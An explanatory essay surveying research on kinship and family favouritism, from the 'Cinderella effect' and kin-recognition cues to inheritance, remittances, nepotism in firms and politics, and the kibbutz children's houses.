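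Daly replied to the 2019 paper in 2022. Nobes (2023), in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"*, writes that Daly largely accepts the lower ratios without admitting what they imply for his earlier claim, and that Daly says very little about fathers' ages. Nobes also says most of Daly's other criticisms are wrong, though this is an opponent's summary. Nobes still agrees that young stepchildren are at greater risk, but thinks other differences between stepfathers and genetic fathers could explain most or all of it.

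A ratio of 100 looks too high for recent Britain, but a ratio of about six is still large. It could reflect a parental drive that responds more strongly to one's own child, other differences between stepfathers and genetic fathers, or both. Daly and Wilson's theory requires only that parental care be somewhat selective, and the households in which abusers spared their own children are better evidence of this than the national ratios.

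### Did parents in the past love their children?

Some historians have doubted that parental love predates modernity. Philippe Ariès argued in *Centuries of Childhood*, published in French in 1960, that medieval society had no idea of childhood as a separate stage of life. He said this did not mean children went unloved, but he also thought parents couldn't let themselves become too attached to babies they would probably lose. Others went further, including Edward Shorter, who wrote in 1975 that "good mothering is an invention of modernization."

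In *Forgotten Children* (1983), Linda Pollock examined more than 400 British and American diaries and autobiographies written between 1500 and 1900. She found parents who worried when their children were ill, enjoyed their company and grieved when they died, with little change over the four centuries. One diarist, the Essex clergyman Ralph Josselin, mourned his eight-year-old daughter Mary in 1650. Child mortality was high throughout most of this period, so the diaries contradict the idea that frequent deaths made parents indifferent.

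Most diarists were fairly well off, so their diaries provide little evidence about parents such as a servant with an illegitimate baby. Other records show that many desperate parents gave up their children. The London Foundling Hospital opened in 1741, and from 1756 to 1760 Parliament paid it to accept every baby brought to its door. Nearly 15,000 arrived in those four years, and about two-thirds died. The hospital kept scraps of fabric and other tokens so that parents could identify a child if they came back. Of the 16,282 babies it took in between 1741 and 1760, families reclaimed 152.

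Infanticide is older and more widespread than foundling homes. In *Homicide* (1988), Daly and Wilson looked at ethnographies of 60 societies. For 35 of those societies, they found descriptions of the circumstances in which parents killed newborns. The most common were that the baby was sick or deformed, that the mother had no help or already had an infant to nurse, or that her husband was not the father.

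The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment has always depended on her prospects of raising the child. A forager who tried to nurse two infants with too little food might lose both, while one who gave up the newborn could keep the older child alive and have another baby later. Natural selection could favour giving up the newborn, however terrible it was for the mother. On this view, the drive to care for a child was conditional, so abandonment isn't evidence that parents in the past didn't love their children.

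Mothers today still sometimes kill or abandon newborns, particularly when they have hidden the pregnancy and have no support. But contraception and legal abortion have made unwanted births rarer, and welfare payments and better medicine help more parents keep a child. The greater affection in modern families may therefore be due to parents less often facing the conditions that once led them to stop caring for a child.

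### How people rank family and mating

In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 7,296 people in 27 countries about what motivates them. Participants rated statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me" and others about wanting a new romantic or sexual partner. In every country, caring for family scored higher than seeking a mate, though there are no surveys of medieval parents to compare with these results.

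The average gap was large, at 1.62 standard deviations. The accepted manuscript reported 1.54, before Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021) fixed coding errors in the Spanish data in *Corrigendum*. Among participants who had children, caring for them scored 1.67 standard deviations above seeking a mate. The gaps were even larger in a separate, older American sample, at 1.78 and 3.21.

The international participants had an average age of 24, and many were students. Their age makes the result more surprising, since young adults have more reason than most people to look for a partner. Few of them had children, so "family" often meant their parents and siblings.

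A bigger problem with the comparison is that people who already have a partner have less reason to want a new one. Their low scores don't show that mate-seeking is a weak drive, just as a low hunger score after a meal doesn't show that hunger is weak. Single people are a fairer test, and among them the gap between family and mate-seeking shrank to 1.03 standard deviations, which is still large.

In *Family still matters*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) extended the survey to 15,915 people in 42 countries and found the same order everywhere. Their first wave included the earlier data, so only part of this result is an independent check. The new wave covered 6,917 people, with an average age of 29, during the pandemic in 2020. In countries surveyed in both waves, care for one's children rose from 5.44 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while mate-seeking fell from 3.36 to 3.17.

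The paper doesn't report an effect size for the difference between these two motives. Its means and standard deviations imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations before the pandemic and 1.75 during it, though only parents answered the questions about children.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and few people like to say that their family doesn't matter to them. When Ko and colleagues asked a different sample to rank their goals, family again came near the top and finding a partner at the bottom, so the questionnaire's wording can't fully explain the result. But those volunteers were interested in life coaching, and most were women who had a partner or children.

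### Time with children since 1965

Time diaries avoid part of this problem because they record what people did, not how much they say they care. *Educational Gradients in Parents' Child-Care Time Across Countries, 1965–2012* (Dotti Sani and Treas, 2016) used diaries from 122,271 parents living with a child under 13 in 11 Western countries. It counted feeding, washing, playing, supervising and help with homework as child care. Mothers' child-care time rose from 54 minutes a day in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and fathers' rose from 16 to 59.

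These figures are a statistical model's estimates of how long parents would spend on childcare if their age, employment and number of children stayed at the average for the whole sample. Only the United States, France and Slovenia had diaries from 1965, and only the United States had any after 2008. French mothers' time fell, and less educated fathers' time didn't change in Slovenia, Norway and France.

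The model also uses a smooth trend, which hides when childcare time changed. *The Rug Rat Race* (Ramey and Ramey, 2010) combined 13 American surveys and found that mothers spent less time on childcare in 1975 than in 1965. A clear rise began only in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2000s. By then, mothers without a degree had added over four hours a week, and mothers with a degree had added over nine.

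Recent American data show that the higher level of childcare time has lasted. Parents averaged 1.36 hours a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parenting Alone* reports that since 2003, married mothers' time has risen from 1.8 hours a day to about 2, and married fathers' from 0.9 to 1.2.

Fathers may still be catching up with mothers in work at home. Axios' *College-educated fathers are stepping it up at home* (2026) reports that college-educated fathers with a partner and young children added more than four hours a week of childcare and housework between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while mothers' hours barely changed.

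Parents spent more time on childcare even as more mothers took paid jobs and birth rates fell. Time is an imperfect measure of parental love, because a forager mother who carried her baby while gathering food might record little "childcare" in a time diary. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that industrial life weakens parents' motivation to care for their children.

### Competition for university places

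Ramey and Ramey doubt that the rise in American childcare time came simply from parents enjoying their children more. They noticed that it coincided with growing competition for places at good universities, and that graduates increased their childcare the most, even though their time was becoming more valuable at work.

In their model, universities admit the best-prepared applicants, and preparation depends on parents' time. As long as the top universities have room for all the children of graduates, those parents have little reason to compete. Once there are more such children than places, each family has to outdo the others, and the amount of preparation needed for admission rises sharply. If 150 children compete for 100 places and every family adds five hours a week, the same 100 children get in, and the families gain nothing from the extra time except whatever the children learn or enjoy.

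Canada is a comparison case because its universities differ less in prestige and give little weight to after-school activities when admitting students. From the mid-1980s, mothers without degrees increased the time they spent on childcare by about the same amount in both countries. Mothers with degrees added almost nine hours a week in the United States but only one in Canada, although the Canadian figures include care for adult relatives.

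In a comment published with Ramey and Ramey's paper, the economist Erik Hurst pointed out that the gap in childcare time between graduate mothers and other mothers was widest when children were furthest from university. Among mothers whose youngest child was under five, graduates spent 9.4 more hours a week on childcare, but the difference was one hour among mothers with only teenagers at home. The gap had also grown least in states without a highly ranked public university, where Hurst expected competition to matter most because local students have no favoured route into one. He suggested that richer parents may choose to spend more of their time on their children, or that the returns to education have risen for everyone.

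British evidence is more favourable to the competition account. Borra and Sevilla (2019), in *Competition for University Places and Parental Time Investments*, found that the gap in parental time between graduates and other parents widened and then narrowed, which a steady rise in income can't easily explain. Using the growth in student numbers during the 1980s, they found that competition could account for when and where the gap changed.

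Competition therefore probably explains some of the extra time that graduates spend with their children, but not most of the time they spend with toddlers, and it doesn't explain why parents without degrees increased their time in Canada too. It also doesn't replace parental love as a motive, since parents compete on behalf of their own children. But it makes the drive harder to satisfy, because each family's extra effort raises the standard other families have to meet.

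## How people recognize kin

People help many relatives besides their children. Selection favours such help when the benefit to the relative (*b*), multiplied by relatedness (*r*), exceeds the cost to the helper (*c*), a condition called Hamilton's rule. If sharing food in a lean season lowers a forager's expected number of surviving children by 0.1, selection favours sharing with a full sibling (*r* = ½) when it raises the sibling's expected number by more than 0.2. For a first cousin (*r* = ⅛), the gain must exceed 0.8.

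Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, tested the rule by asking people how much they would pay for someone else to receive $50. According to MIT Sloan, the recipients included twins, siblings, half-siblings, cousins and strangers. If Hamilton's rule applied to dollars as it does to offspring, a person would pay up to $25 for a full sibling, $12.50 for a half-sibling and $6.25 for a cousin. The answers agreed well with the rule, and relatedness explained almost all the variation in them, even when the analysis included how long the two people had lived together. But the participants already knew how they were related to each recipient. It is harder to explain how human ancestors, who knew nothing about genes, could have treated relatives according to relatedness.

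### Why the brain needs cues

Nobody can perceive relatedness directly. A child also can't learn from experience which cues indicate it, because checking a cue would require already knowing who the relatives are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, infer that selection must have built in the cues.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, give two reasons why children would have identified kin poorly by relying on what adults told them. First, kinship words often ignore genetics. English speakers, for example, use "aunt" for both a mother's sister and an uncle's wife. Second, adults have their own interests. A mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another is equally related to all three, so selection favours mothers who encourage their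 children to value one another equally. But each son is more closely related to his brother (½) than to his half-sister (¼).

Other animals recognize kin without words. Many birds feed any chick in their nest, which works well unless a cuckoo has laid an egg there. Belding's ground squirrels are less aggressive towards squirrels they grew up with, related or not. Females are also less aggressive towards sisters they have never met, apparently because they can recognize relatives by smell.

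### Two cues for siblings

When a child in a foraging group saw their mother constantly caring for a newborn, the baby was almost certainly a sibling. Only older children could use this cue, because younger ones hadn't been born when their older siblings were babies. Lieberman and colleagues therefore predicted that younger children would recognize siblings by how long they had lived together while growing up.

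They also proposed that the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person. A high estimate would increase both willingness to help that person and aversion to sex with them. Selection favours this aversion because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant.

The researchers tested these predictions on more than 600 people. To measure altruism, they asked participants how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Other participants rated their disgust at the idea of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts, including consensual incest between siblings they did not know, by how wrong they considered them.

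Among participants who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, years of shared residence correlated at 0.41 with altruism and at 0.24 to 0.38 with the measures of aversion. Among those who had seen this, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.05, and altruism was high however long the two had lived together. Younger siblings needed roughly 14 to 18 years of shared residence to reach that level of altruism.

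Years spent living with a sibling of the other sex predicted stronger condemnation of incest, but years with a sibling of the same sex did not. Shared residence also did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general. These results are hard to explain as the effect of a generally close or traditional family.

The researchers couldn't establish whether participants had seen their mother with the newborn sibling. They assumed so if participants had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain they shared a mother, so the measure partly reflects a belief about kinship. However, the two criteria together predicted altruism better than either one alone.

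Lieberman and colleagues also studied people who knew that their older step- or adoptive siblings were unrelated to them. Years of shared residence still correlated with altruism (0.38, in 22 pairs) and with men's sexual disgust (0.47, in 16 pairs). The researchers conclude that cues such as shared residence outweigh beliefs about kinship when the two conflict. This holds better for sexual aversion than for altruism. Among younger siblings in general, beliefs predicted altruism after controlling for shared residence (partial correlation 0.29) more strongly than shared residence did after controlling for beliefs (0.12).

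Sznycer and colleagues repeated the altruism tests in California, Hawaii, Belgium and a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. Shared residence correlated with altruism at 0.35 to 0.63 where the newborn cue was absent. The correlation was only 0.19 in Argentina, but participants there answered a single question about helping, and their scores, which averaged 8.57 out of 9, were so high that they could vary little. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no detectable effect, although few participants had seen only one parent with the baby.

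Some other studies of siblings fit the theory less well. Khan, Brewer and Archer (2020), in *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression*, found that people felt no closer to full siblings than to half-siblings, and reported more conflict with full siblings. Full siblings may have more chances to fight, since they usually spend more of their childhood together. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, living with a sibling of the other sex did not have the expected effect on aversion to inbreeding, but the sample was small. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* fits the theory better, because it found that shared residence influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

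### Unrelated children who grew up together

In 1891, the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. If he was right, unrelated people raised together should develop it too, and two unusual customs made it possible to test this.

In northern Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) summarizes his results from more than 14,000 marriages. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. The differences were larger when the girl had joined the family before age three.

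Critics pointed out that minor marriages had lower status, and that an adopted girl might have resented a family that treated her worse than its son. Wolf rejected these alternative explanations, but they are hard to rule out using records of births and divorces. Couples in minor marriages also had more than four children on average, so any aversion was far from complete.

The other custom comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children of the same age together in a communal house, where the children also slept. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in this system. Only 14, or 0.5%, were between members of the same peer group, although he had calculated that about 4% would be expected in small groups. None of these 14 couples had been raised together throughout their first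 six years.

Shor (2015) notes in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that when John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data, he found about as many marriages as would be expected given the other partners available. Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction, since most young people from the kibbutzim left for military service and met many others before marrying.

Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had spent at least their first six years in a communal peer group. Just over half had felt moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, 43% had been indifferent, and only two people described aversion. Few had acted on their attraction. Half of the interviewees said they had not wanted to damage the group, and many remembered disapproval of relationships within it.

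The kibbutz interviews are strong evidence against a reliable sexual aversion between peers raised together, but they don't show that growing up together had no effect. Someone attracted to one peer and indifferent to five others counted as attracted, and the study didn't compare attraction within the group with attraction to people outside it. Critics also argued that younger interviewees had spent too much time with their parents to have had a typical kibbutz childhood. Shor and Simchai (2012) rejected this reading of their findings.

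Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tried to measure attraction more directly in a 2012 survey, but it had only 49 participants. Shor reports that men were less attracted to female peers they had lived with for longer, while women showed the opposite pattern.

The two-cue theory may help explain why the kibbutz effect was weak. Kibbutz children did not see their own mothers care for their peers as newborns, so shared residence was their only cue. In Taiwan, a boy could have watched his mother care for an adopted baby, which would make early adoption especially effective at reducing attraction. Sznycer and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the two cues together account for the Taiwanese fertility pattern. Overall, the evidence better supports reduced attraction than the strong aversion Westermarck described.

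### Enduring pain for relatives

Most evidence on helping relatives comes from what people say they would do. *Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) instead tested how long people would endure pain. Participants sat against a wall without a chair, thighs level with the floor, for as long as they could. The position becomes painful, steeply so after about 100 seconds. The longer participants held it, the more money went to a recipient, and they knew in advance whether that was themselves or a particular relative.

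In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence, for themselves or a relative, for every 20 seconds of discomfort they endured. They held on longest for themselves, and longer for a parent or sibling than for relatives who shared a quarter of their genes, such as aunts and grandparents. Overall, their times for this last group and for cousins did not differ, though men held on longer for cousins.

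A second experiment, with 40 London students, added a best friend and a children's charity as beneficiaries. Students again held on for less time for more distant relatives, but about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves. The researchers also tested Zulu participants in South Africa. People in both countries generally endured more for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness.

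The experiments are good evidence that people favour kin in what they do, not only in what they say, but they test only part of Hamilton's rule. They did not measure whether the benefit to the relative, weighted by relatedness, exceeded the loss to the helper. They also couldn't separate relatedness from the cues that usually go with it, since most people grow up with their siblings but not their cousins.

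### Relatives who meet as strangers

Adoption can separate siblings before either cue takes effect. If they meet as adults, they may feel no more for each other than strangers do and may lack the usual sexual aversion. Counsellors who work with reunited families have reported attraction between siblings, but nobody knows how common it is.

Sperm donation creates the same problem on a larger scale, because children of one donor are half-siblings, with a relatedness of ¼, but usually grow up in different homes with different mothers. In 2023, a Dutch court barred a man who had fathered at least 550 children from donating to more parents. Many countries limit the number of families per donor, partly to keep half-siblings from unknowingly becoming couples. People can recognize relatives from physical features at better than chance, which might provide some warning, but no regulator relies on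 this.

In these cases people are genetically related but the cues to kinship are missing, whereas children in a kibbutz house had a cue but no shared parents. Attachment to siblings therefore depends on a childhood arrangement that used to accompany relatedness. It still usually matches relatedness today because most siblings share a home and a mother, but not where adoption, donation or communal upbringing separates the household from descent. Parents' bonds with unrelated adopted children also form without relatedness.

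Knowing that someone is a relative can partly replace the missing cues of a shared childhood. Many donor-conceived people use DNA tests and registries to look for half-siblings. In *Random Families* (2019), the sociologists Rosanna Hertz and Margaret Nelson describe groups of these half-siblings, some of whom became close while others drifted apart. This fits the finding that beliefs about kinship predict altruism independently of shared residence.

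### Brothers in name

Armies, churches, trade unions and political movements often call their members brothers and sisters. Italy's national anthem opens by addressing the "brothers of Italy". Anthropologists call such ties fictive kinship. Real kinship systems also depend partly on convention. McNamara and Henrich (2016) describe how kinship norms unite or divide relatives independently of genetics.

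Kinship terms might work by triggering the drive to help kin. But if they raised the brain's estimate of relatedness, they should also reduce sexual attraction. Church members who call one another "brother" and "sister" regularly marry each other, and armies that recruit both sexes need rules about relationships between soldiers. The words alone evidently don't make people treat one another as siblings in this respect.

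Comrades whose lives depend on one another have good reason to form strong attachments without mistaking each other for kin. Calling a comrade "brother" may mainly express that attachment or remind people of the loyalty they owe.

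## Family favouritism in modern economies and states

People may leave their own money to relatives, and in most countries they are expected to. But a manager who hires a nephew over a better applicant, or an official who gives a cousin a contract, breaks a rule or at least a norm. Attachment to kin influences people in both situations. Wealth, useful contacts and social pressure do too, and can produce the same behaviour without much affection.

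### Wills

A will takes effect after its writer has died, so the beneficiaries can't return the favour. *Inheritance of wealth as human kin investment* (Smith, Kish and Crawford, 1987) examined 1,000 randomly selected wills from British Columbia. Spouses received 36.9% of the wealth. Children and siblings, who share half their genes with the deceased, received 46.5%, and relatives who share a quarter received 8.3%. Cousins received less than 1%, and organizations and people outside the family received the remaining 7.7%.

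Relatedness alone doesn't explain these shares. Children received 38.6% and siblings only 7.9%, although both are equally closely related to the deceased. Smith and colleagues had predicted this, because when someone dies old, their siblings are usually past having children, but their sons and daughters may not be. But *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* points out that the analysis did not control for age, and that inheritance customs may influence what people write in their wills. The totals also depend on how many relatives of each kind are still alive.

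The law may also have affected these bequests. *BC Wills Variation Act* explains that a spouse or child in British Columbia can ask a court to change a will that does not provide for them adequately, so some parents may have left their children more than they wanted to. But siblings and cousins have no such right, so the law can't explain why siblings received over ten times as much as cousins.

Spouses are not genetic relatives, but widows often leave what remains to the couple's children, so part of the spouses' share also reaches kin. The wills suggest a strong preference for close family in a rich, urban society where people could easily have left everything to friends or a hospital.

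### Money sent home

Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, according to a report by the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, summarized in *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (Global Issues, 2026). About 220 million people support an estimated 1.1 billion relatives this way, typically sending $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year. Roughly three-quarters of the money pays for immediate needs such as food and housing.

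These remittances total more than four times official development aid. They rose by 94% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of migrants from these countries rose by 28%, so the average migrant sent about 50% more, before adjusting for inflation. Remittances also depend on what migrants can earn. Remittances to Mexico fell by 3.9% in 2025, which the Inter-American Development Bank attributes partly to fewer Mexicans working in the United States.

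These totals measure family support imperfectly. The World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances* notes that its figures include employees' pay as well as personal transfers, and a worker who crosses a border each day may spend that pay on themselves. In *The Geography of Remittances*, Clemens and Huckstep (2026) warn that information about these flows has worsened in recent years.

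Some migrants have selfish reasons to send money home. In Botswana, Robert Lucas and Oded Stark (1985) found that sons sent more to families with larger cattle herds, which the sons could hope to inherit. Families with cattle also received more during droughts. In the Philippines, Dean Yang and HwaJung Choi (2007) found that when changes in rainfall reduced the income of households with a member overseas, remittances replaced about 60% of the loss. Migrants might send this help out of love or because they expect the same help in return.

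Relatives can also demand money from people who would prefer to keep it. Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier (2016) gave women in rural Kenya money to invest and varied whether others could see the results. Many women chose less profitable investments when this let them hide how much they had received, and the effect was largest among those with relatives present. The women behaved as if they expected to give away about 4% of any income others could see.

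Migrants send money home out of affection and obligation, and as a form of insurance. The global total of remittances doesn't show how much each motive contributes. The obligations and insurance are still mainly between relatives, although banks and insurers now offer migrants other ways to save and protect themselves.

### Jobs at a parent's firm

Corak and Piraino (2011), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers*, used Canadian tax records to follow 71,215 pairs of fathers and sons. By age 33, about 40% of the sons had worked at some point for an employer that had also employed their father, many of them in a teenage or first job. Only 5.6% had the same main employer at 33 that their father had when the sons were teenagers. Excluding firms that had closed or no longer employed people of the sons' age raises this figure to as much as 9.4%.

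Fathers and sons often live in the same area and enter the same industry, so some would share an employer by chance. To estimate how many, Corak and Piraino randomly reassigned sons to employers. Even within each son's own industry and small region, only about 1.5% ended up with their father's main employer. The link was strongest among the rich, with almost 70% of sons of top 1% earners having at some point worked for one of their father's employers. Denmark has a very different labour market, but Corak reports in *A little secret Denmark shares with Canada about social mobility* (2012) that about 30% of young Danes had also worked for a firm that employed their father.

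A son may also join a firm similar to his father's without any help, because the two share skills or tastes. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers*, Staiger (2025) used American payroll and census records and found that 5% of young people held their first stable job at a parent's employer, and 29% had worked for a parent's employer by age 30. To separate the effect of connections from that of shared skills and tastes, Staiger looked at parents who changed firms around the time their child started work. A firm that the parent had recently joined should suit the child about as well as one that the parent would join two or three years later, but the parent has a connection only at the first.

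Children were five times as likely to work for a firm their parent had already joined as for one their parent joined later. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise alike, four in five children who worked at a parent's firm got there through the connection. Parents may already know people at firms they later join, so this estimate could understate the role of connections.

Working for a parent's employer also raised a young person's initial pay by 24%, mainly because these firms paid all their workers well. Staiger estimated this by comparing children whose parents worked for the same firm but who entered the labour market in years when it was hiring more or fewer people. Most of the parents were ordinary employees. Siblings without a college degree were almost twice as likely to take such a job as siblings with one, so many parents were evidently helping a child who had few other options.

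Firms might want to hire employees' children because a trusted employee can vouch for a child's reliability. But parents may accept smaller raises in exchange for the job. In Sweden, Francis Kramarz and Oskar Nordström Skans (2014) found that parents' wage growth dropped sharply when their child joined the same workplace, even though the firms' profits tended to be growing. They also found that parents mattered much more for where young people found work than weaker contacts did, such as the parents of classmates.

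Information and influence determine how much a parent can do, but they do not explain why a parent uses them for a son or daughter when a neighbour's child would be just as easy to recommend. Attachment is the obvious reason, and parents also benefit financially, because a child with a good job costs them less to support.

### Family firms

An owner who hands the company to a son or daughter may lose money as a result. Simply comparing family successions with others can't show whether this is true, because owners may choose a relative when the business is doing well, or keep a struggling firm in the family because no outsider wants to run it.

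Morten Bennedsen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), a study of more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Denmark. They used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is random and should have little effect on the business but affects who takes over. A relative succeeded in 39% of cases when the first child was a boy and in 29% when it was a girl. This difference let the researchers estimate what happens to firms that pass to a relative only because the first child was a boy.

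Firms taken over by a relative had lower annual operating profits than they would have had under an outsider, by at least 4% of the value of their assets. A company with $10 million in assets that would have earned $1 million a year under an outsider would earn at most $600,000 under a relative. The reduction was larger in fast-growing industries and in those that relied on highly skilled workers.

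Some owners may have valued a child's career, or the family's control, more than the lost profit, so the loss doesn't prove they were making a mistake. Relatedness can't explain the preference for sons, since a daughter shares just as many genes, and custom influenced which child the owner chose.

Some Japanese families keep control of their firms without relying on a son's ability by legally adopting a promising adult as heir. The adopted heir takes the family name and often marries the owner's daughter, in which case the owner's grandchildren can still inherit the firm. Vikas Mehrotra and colleagues (2013) found that listed firms run by adopted heirs performed better than those run by heirs related by blood.

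### Political dynasties

*Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2009) traced the family ties of everyone who served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1996. About 8.7% of members had a relative who had entered Congress before them. The share fell from 11% in the period up to 1858 to 7% after 1966.

Politics still runs in families much more than other occupations do. The father of an American doctor was about 24 times as likely to be a doctor as fathers in general. For plumbers the ratio was about 15, and for members of Congress elected in the 1990s it was at least 354.

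Holding office seems to help a politician's relatives win it, apart from any political talent or ambition that runs in the family. Dal Bó and colleagues compared members of Congress who narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with members who narrowly lost. Luck decides many such contests, so the two groups should come from similar families. Of those who won by less than 2.5% of the vote, 8.2% later had a relative in Congress, compared with 3.6% of those who lost by less than that. The percentages represent only about 22 of 267 winners and nine of 253 losers, but a wider margin and a second method gave similar results.

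Van Coppenolle, in *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, applied this method to British members of Parliament after 1832 but found no evidence that a longer career made a dynasty more likely. A few established families dominated politics in that period and may have left little room for new ones.

Political dynasties are also weak evidence of affection between relatives. A famous surname can win votes for a niece whom the politician barely knows, and voters or party officials make the final choice. Dal Bó and colleagues found fewer dynastic legislators in states where the parties competed closely, possibly because party leaders are freer to favour people they know when they are sure of winning. Wills, and the wages that Swedish parents seem to have given up, are better evidence of what people will sacrifice for relatives.

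### Clergy, eunuchs and slave soldiers

Some rulers and religious leaders went beyond banning favouritism and tried to recruit people who had no family to favour. The medieval Western Church worried that married priests would treat church land and posts as their children's inheritance. It had long discouraged priests from marrying, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council declared such marriages invalid.

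Celibacy prevented Catholic priests from having legitimate children, but they still had brothers, sisters and nephews to favour. The word "nepotism" comes from the Italian *nipote*, which can mean a nephew or a grandchild, because popes so often promoted theirs. Paul III, who had fathered children before he became a priest, made two teenage grandsons cardinals in 1534. In 1692, Innocent XII finally forbade popes to give estates, offices or revenues to their relatives. The celibacy rule partly achieved its purpose, since parishes and bishoprics did not become the legal property of priestly families. It still applies to most Catholic priests.

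Chinese emperors employed eunuchs partly because men who could not have sons seemed less likely to build rival dynasties. But eunuchs still had relatives, and they could adopt. In 135 CE, the Han court allowed them to pass noble titles to adopted sons. Through adoption, the powerful eunuch Cao Teng became the grandfather of Cao Cao, the leading warlord of the age. In 220, Cao Cao's son deposed the last Han emperor and took the throne. Eunuchs probably had motives besides affection for adopting, because a man needed an heir to carry out the rites for his ancestors.

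Slave armies separated recruits from their families more completely. The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517, bought boys from the steppe and the Caucasus, trained them as cavalry and then freed them. Their sons were born free and usually could not enter the same elite regiments. Many officers still passed wealth on through religious endowments that paid their descendants. The throne stayed mostly in the family of one sultan, Qalawun, for about a century.

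The Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from the Balkans to serve as Janissaries, an elite infantry corps whose soldiers could not marry at first. During the sixteenth century, the sultans relaxed this rule and soldiers began to enrol their sons. By the eighteenth century, the levy of boys had largely ended, and many men held their places through family ties or payment. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

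The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011), sees such cases as part of a general tendency for officials to return to favouring family and friends unless strong incentives stop them. The pattern is real, but these institutions worked for generations before they weakened, and soldiers had practical reasons to want a secure income for their sons.

Modern states usually allow officials to have families but restrict what they can do for them. Competitive examinations limit a minister's choice of clerks, and a 1967 US law bars federal officials from appointing relatives to agencies they control. Such rules don't require officials to stop caring about their children, which may be one reason the rules have been easier to maintain than bans on having families.

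### The end of the children's houses

The founders of the kibbutzim wanted to free women for other work and to make the community, more than the family, the centre of a child's life. Children were raised in communal houses from infancy and spent only a few hours with their parents each afternoon.

Parents on kibbutzim continued to prefer their own children even when the children slept in communal houses. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher described mothers pressing for more time with their children and for the right to have them sleep at home. One kibbutz after another agreed, and by the late 1990s communal sleeping had effectively disappeared.

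Some evidence suggests that sleeping away from their parents was also hard on kibbutz infants. Abraham Sagi and colleagues (1994) studied 48 kibbutz babies, all of whom spent the day in communal care. Of those who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mother, compared with 48% of those who slept in a children's house. Securely attached babies sought comfort from their mother after a brief separation and then calmed down. At night, a few watchwomen looked after many children, so a crying baby often waited for someone it did not know well.

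Parental attachment was one of several reasons the kibbutzim ended communal sleeping. They had also become rich enough to build larger apartments, and their members' commitment to collective life was weakening in other ways too. Still, families ended the practice in communities whose members had joined voluntarily and believed in equality, and those who wanted something different for their own children had often grown up in the system themselves.

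### Where wider kinship weakened

Obligations to more distant relatives have been much less durable. In many societies, clans own land collectively, arrange marriages and avenge injuries to their members. Most people in north-western Europe and North America belong to no such group and may not know their second cousins' names.

In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2019) trace part of this difference to the Western Church. The Church began banning cousin marriage in about the sixth century and had extended the ban to sixth cousins by the eleventh. It also opposed polygamy and marriage to a dead spouse's relatives. Clans had used such marriages to keep property and alliances within the group. Without them, people had to marry outsiders, and households became smaller and more independent.

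One study measured how many centuries each country's population had spent under the Western Church by 1500, adjusting for later migration. Its index of kinship intensity combined customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy, clan organization and living with extended family. Countries with longer exposure to the Church tended to have weaker kinship ties, and countries with weaker ties tended to show more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers across 24 psychological measures. For example, diplomats in New York from countries with weaker kinship ties left fewer parking tickets unpaid when immunity protected them from fines.

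Countries with a long Catholic history also share much else, including trade routes and political institutions, so comparing countries can't establish causation. Schulz and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared regions within Europe, and when they compared immigrants' children who grew up in the same European country. These comparisons make the theory more plausible, though exposure to the Church was not randomly assigned in any of them.

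In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Benjamin Enke (2019) used anthropologists' records of preindustrial societies to study how kinship relates to morality. People whose ancestors lived in tight kinship groups tended to put loyalty to their own community first, trust outsiders less and feel shame before others. People from societies with looser kinship put more weight on rules that apply to everyone and on private guilt. Enke argues that each set of values supports a different way of enforcing cooperation. When people do business mostly with relatives, loyalty and reputation within the group are enough, but trade among strangers requires people to treat outsiders fairly too.

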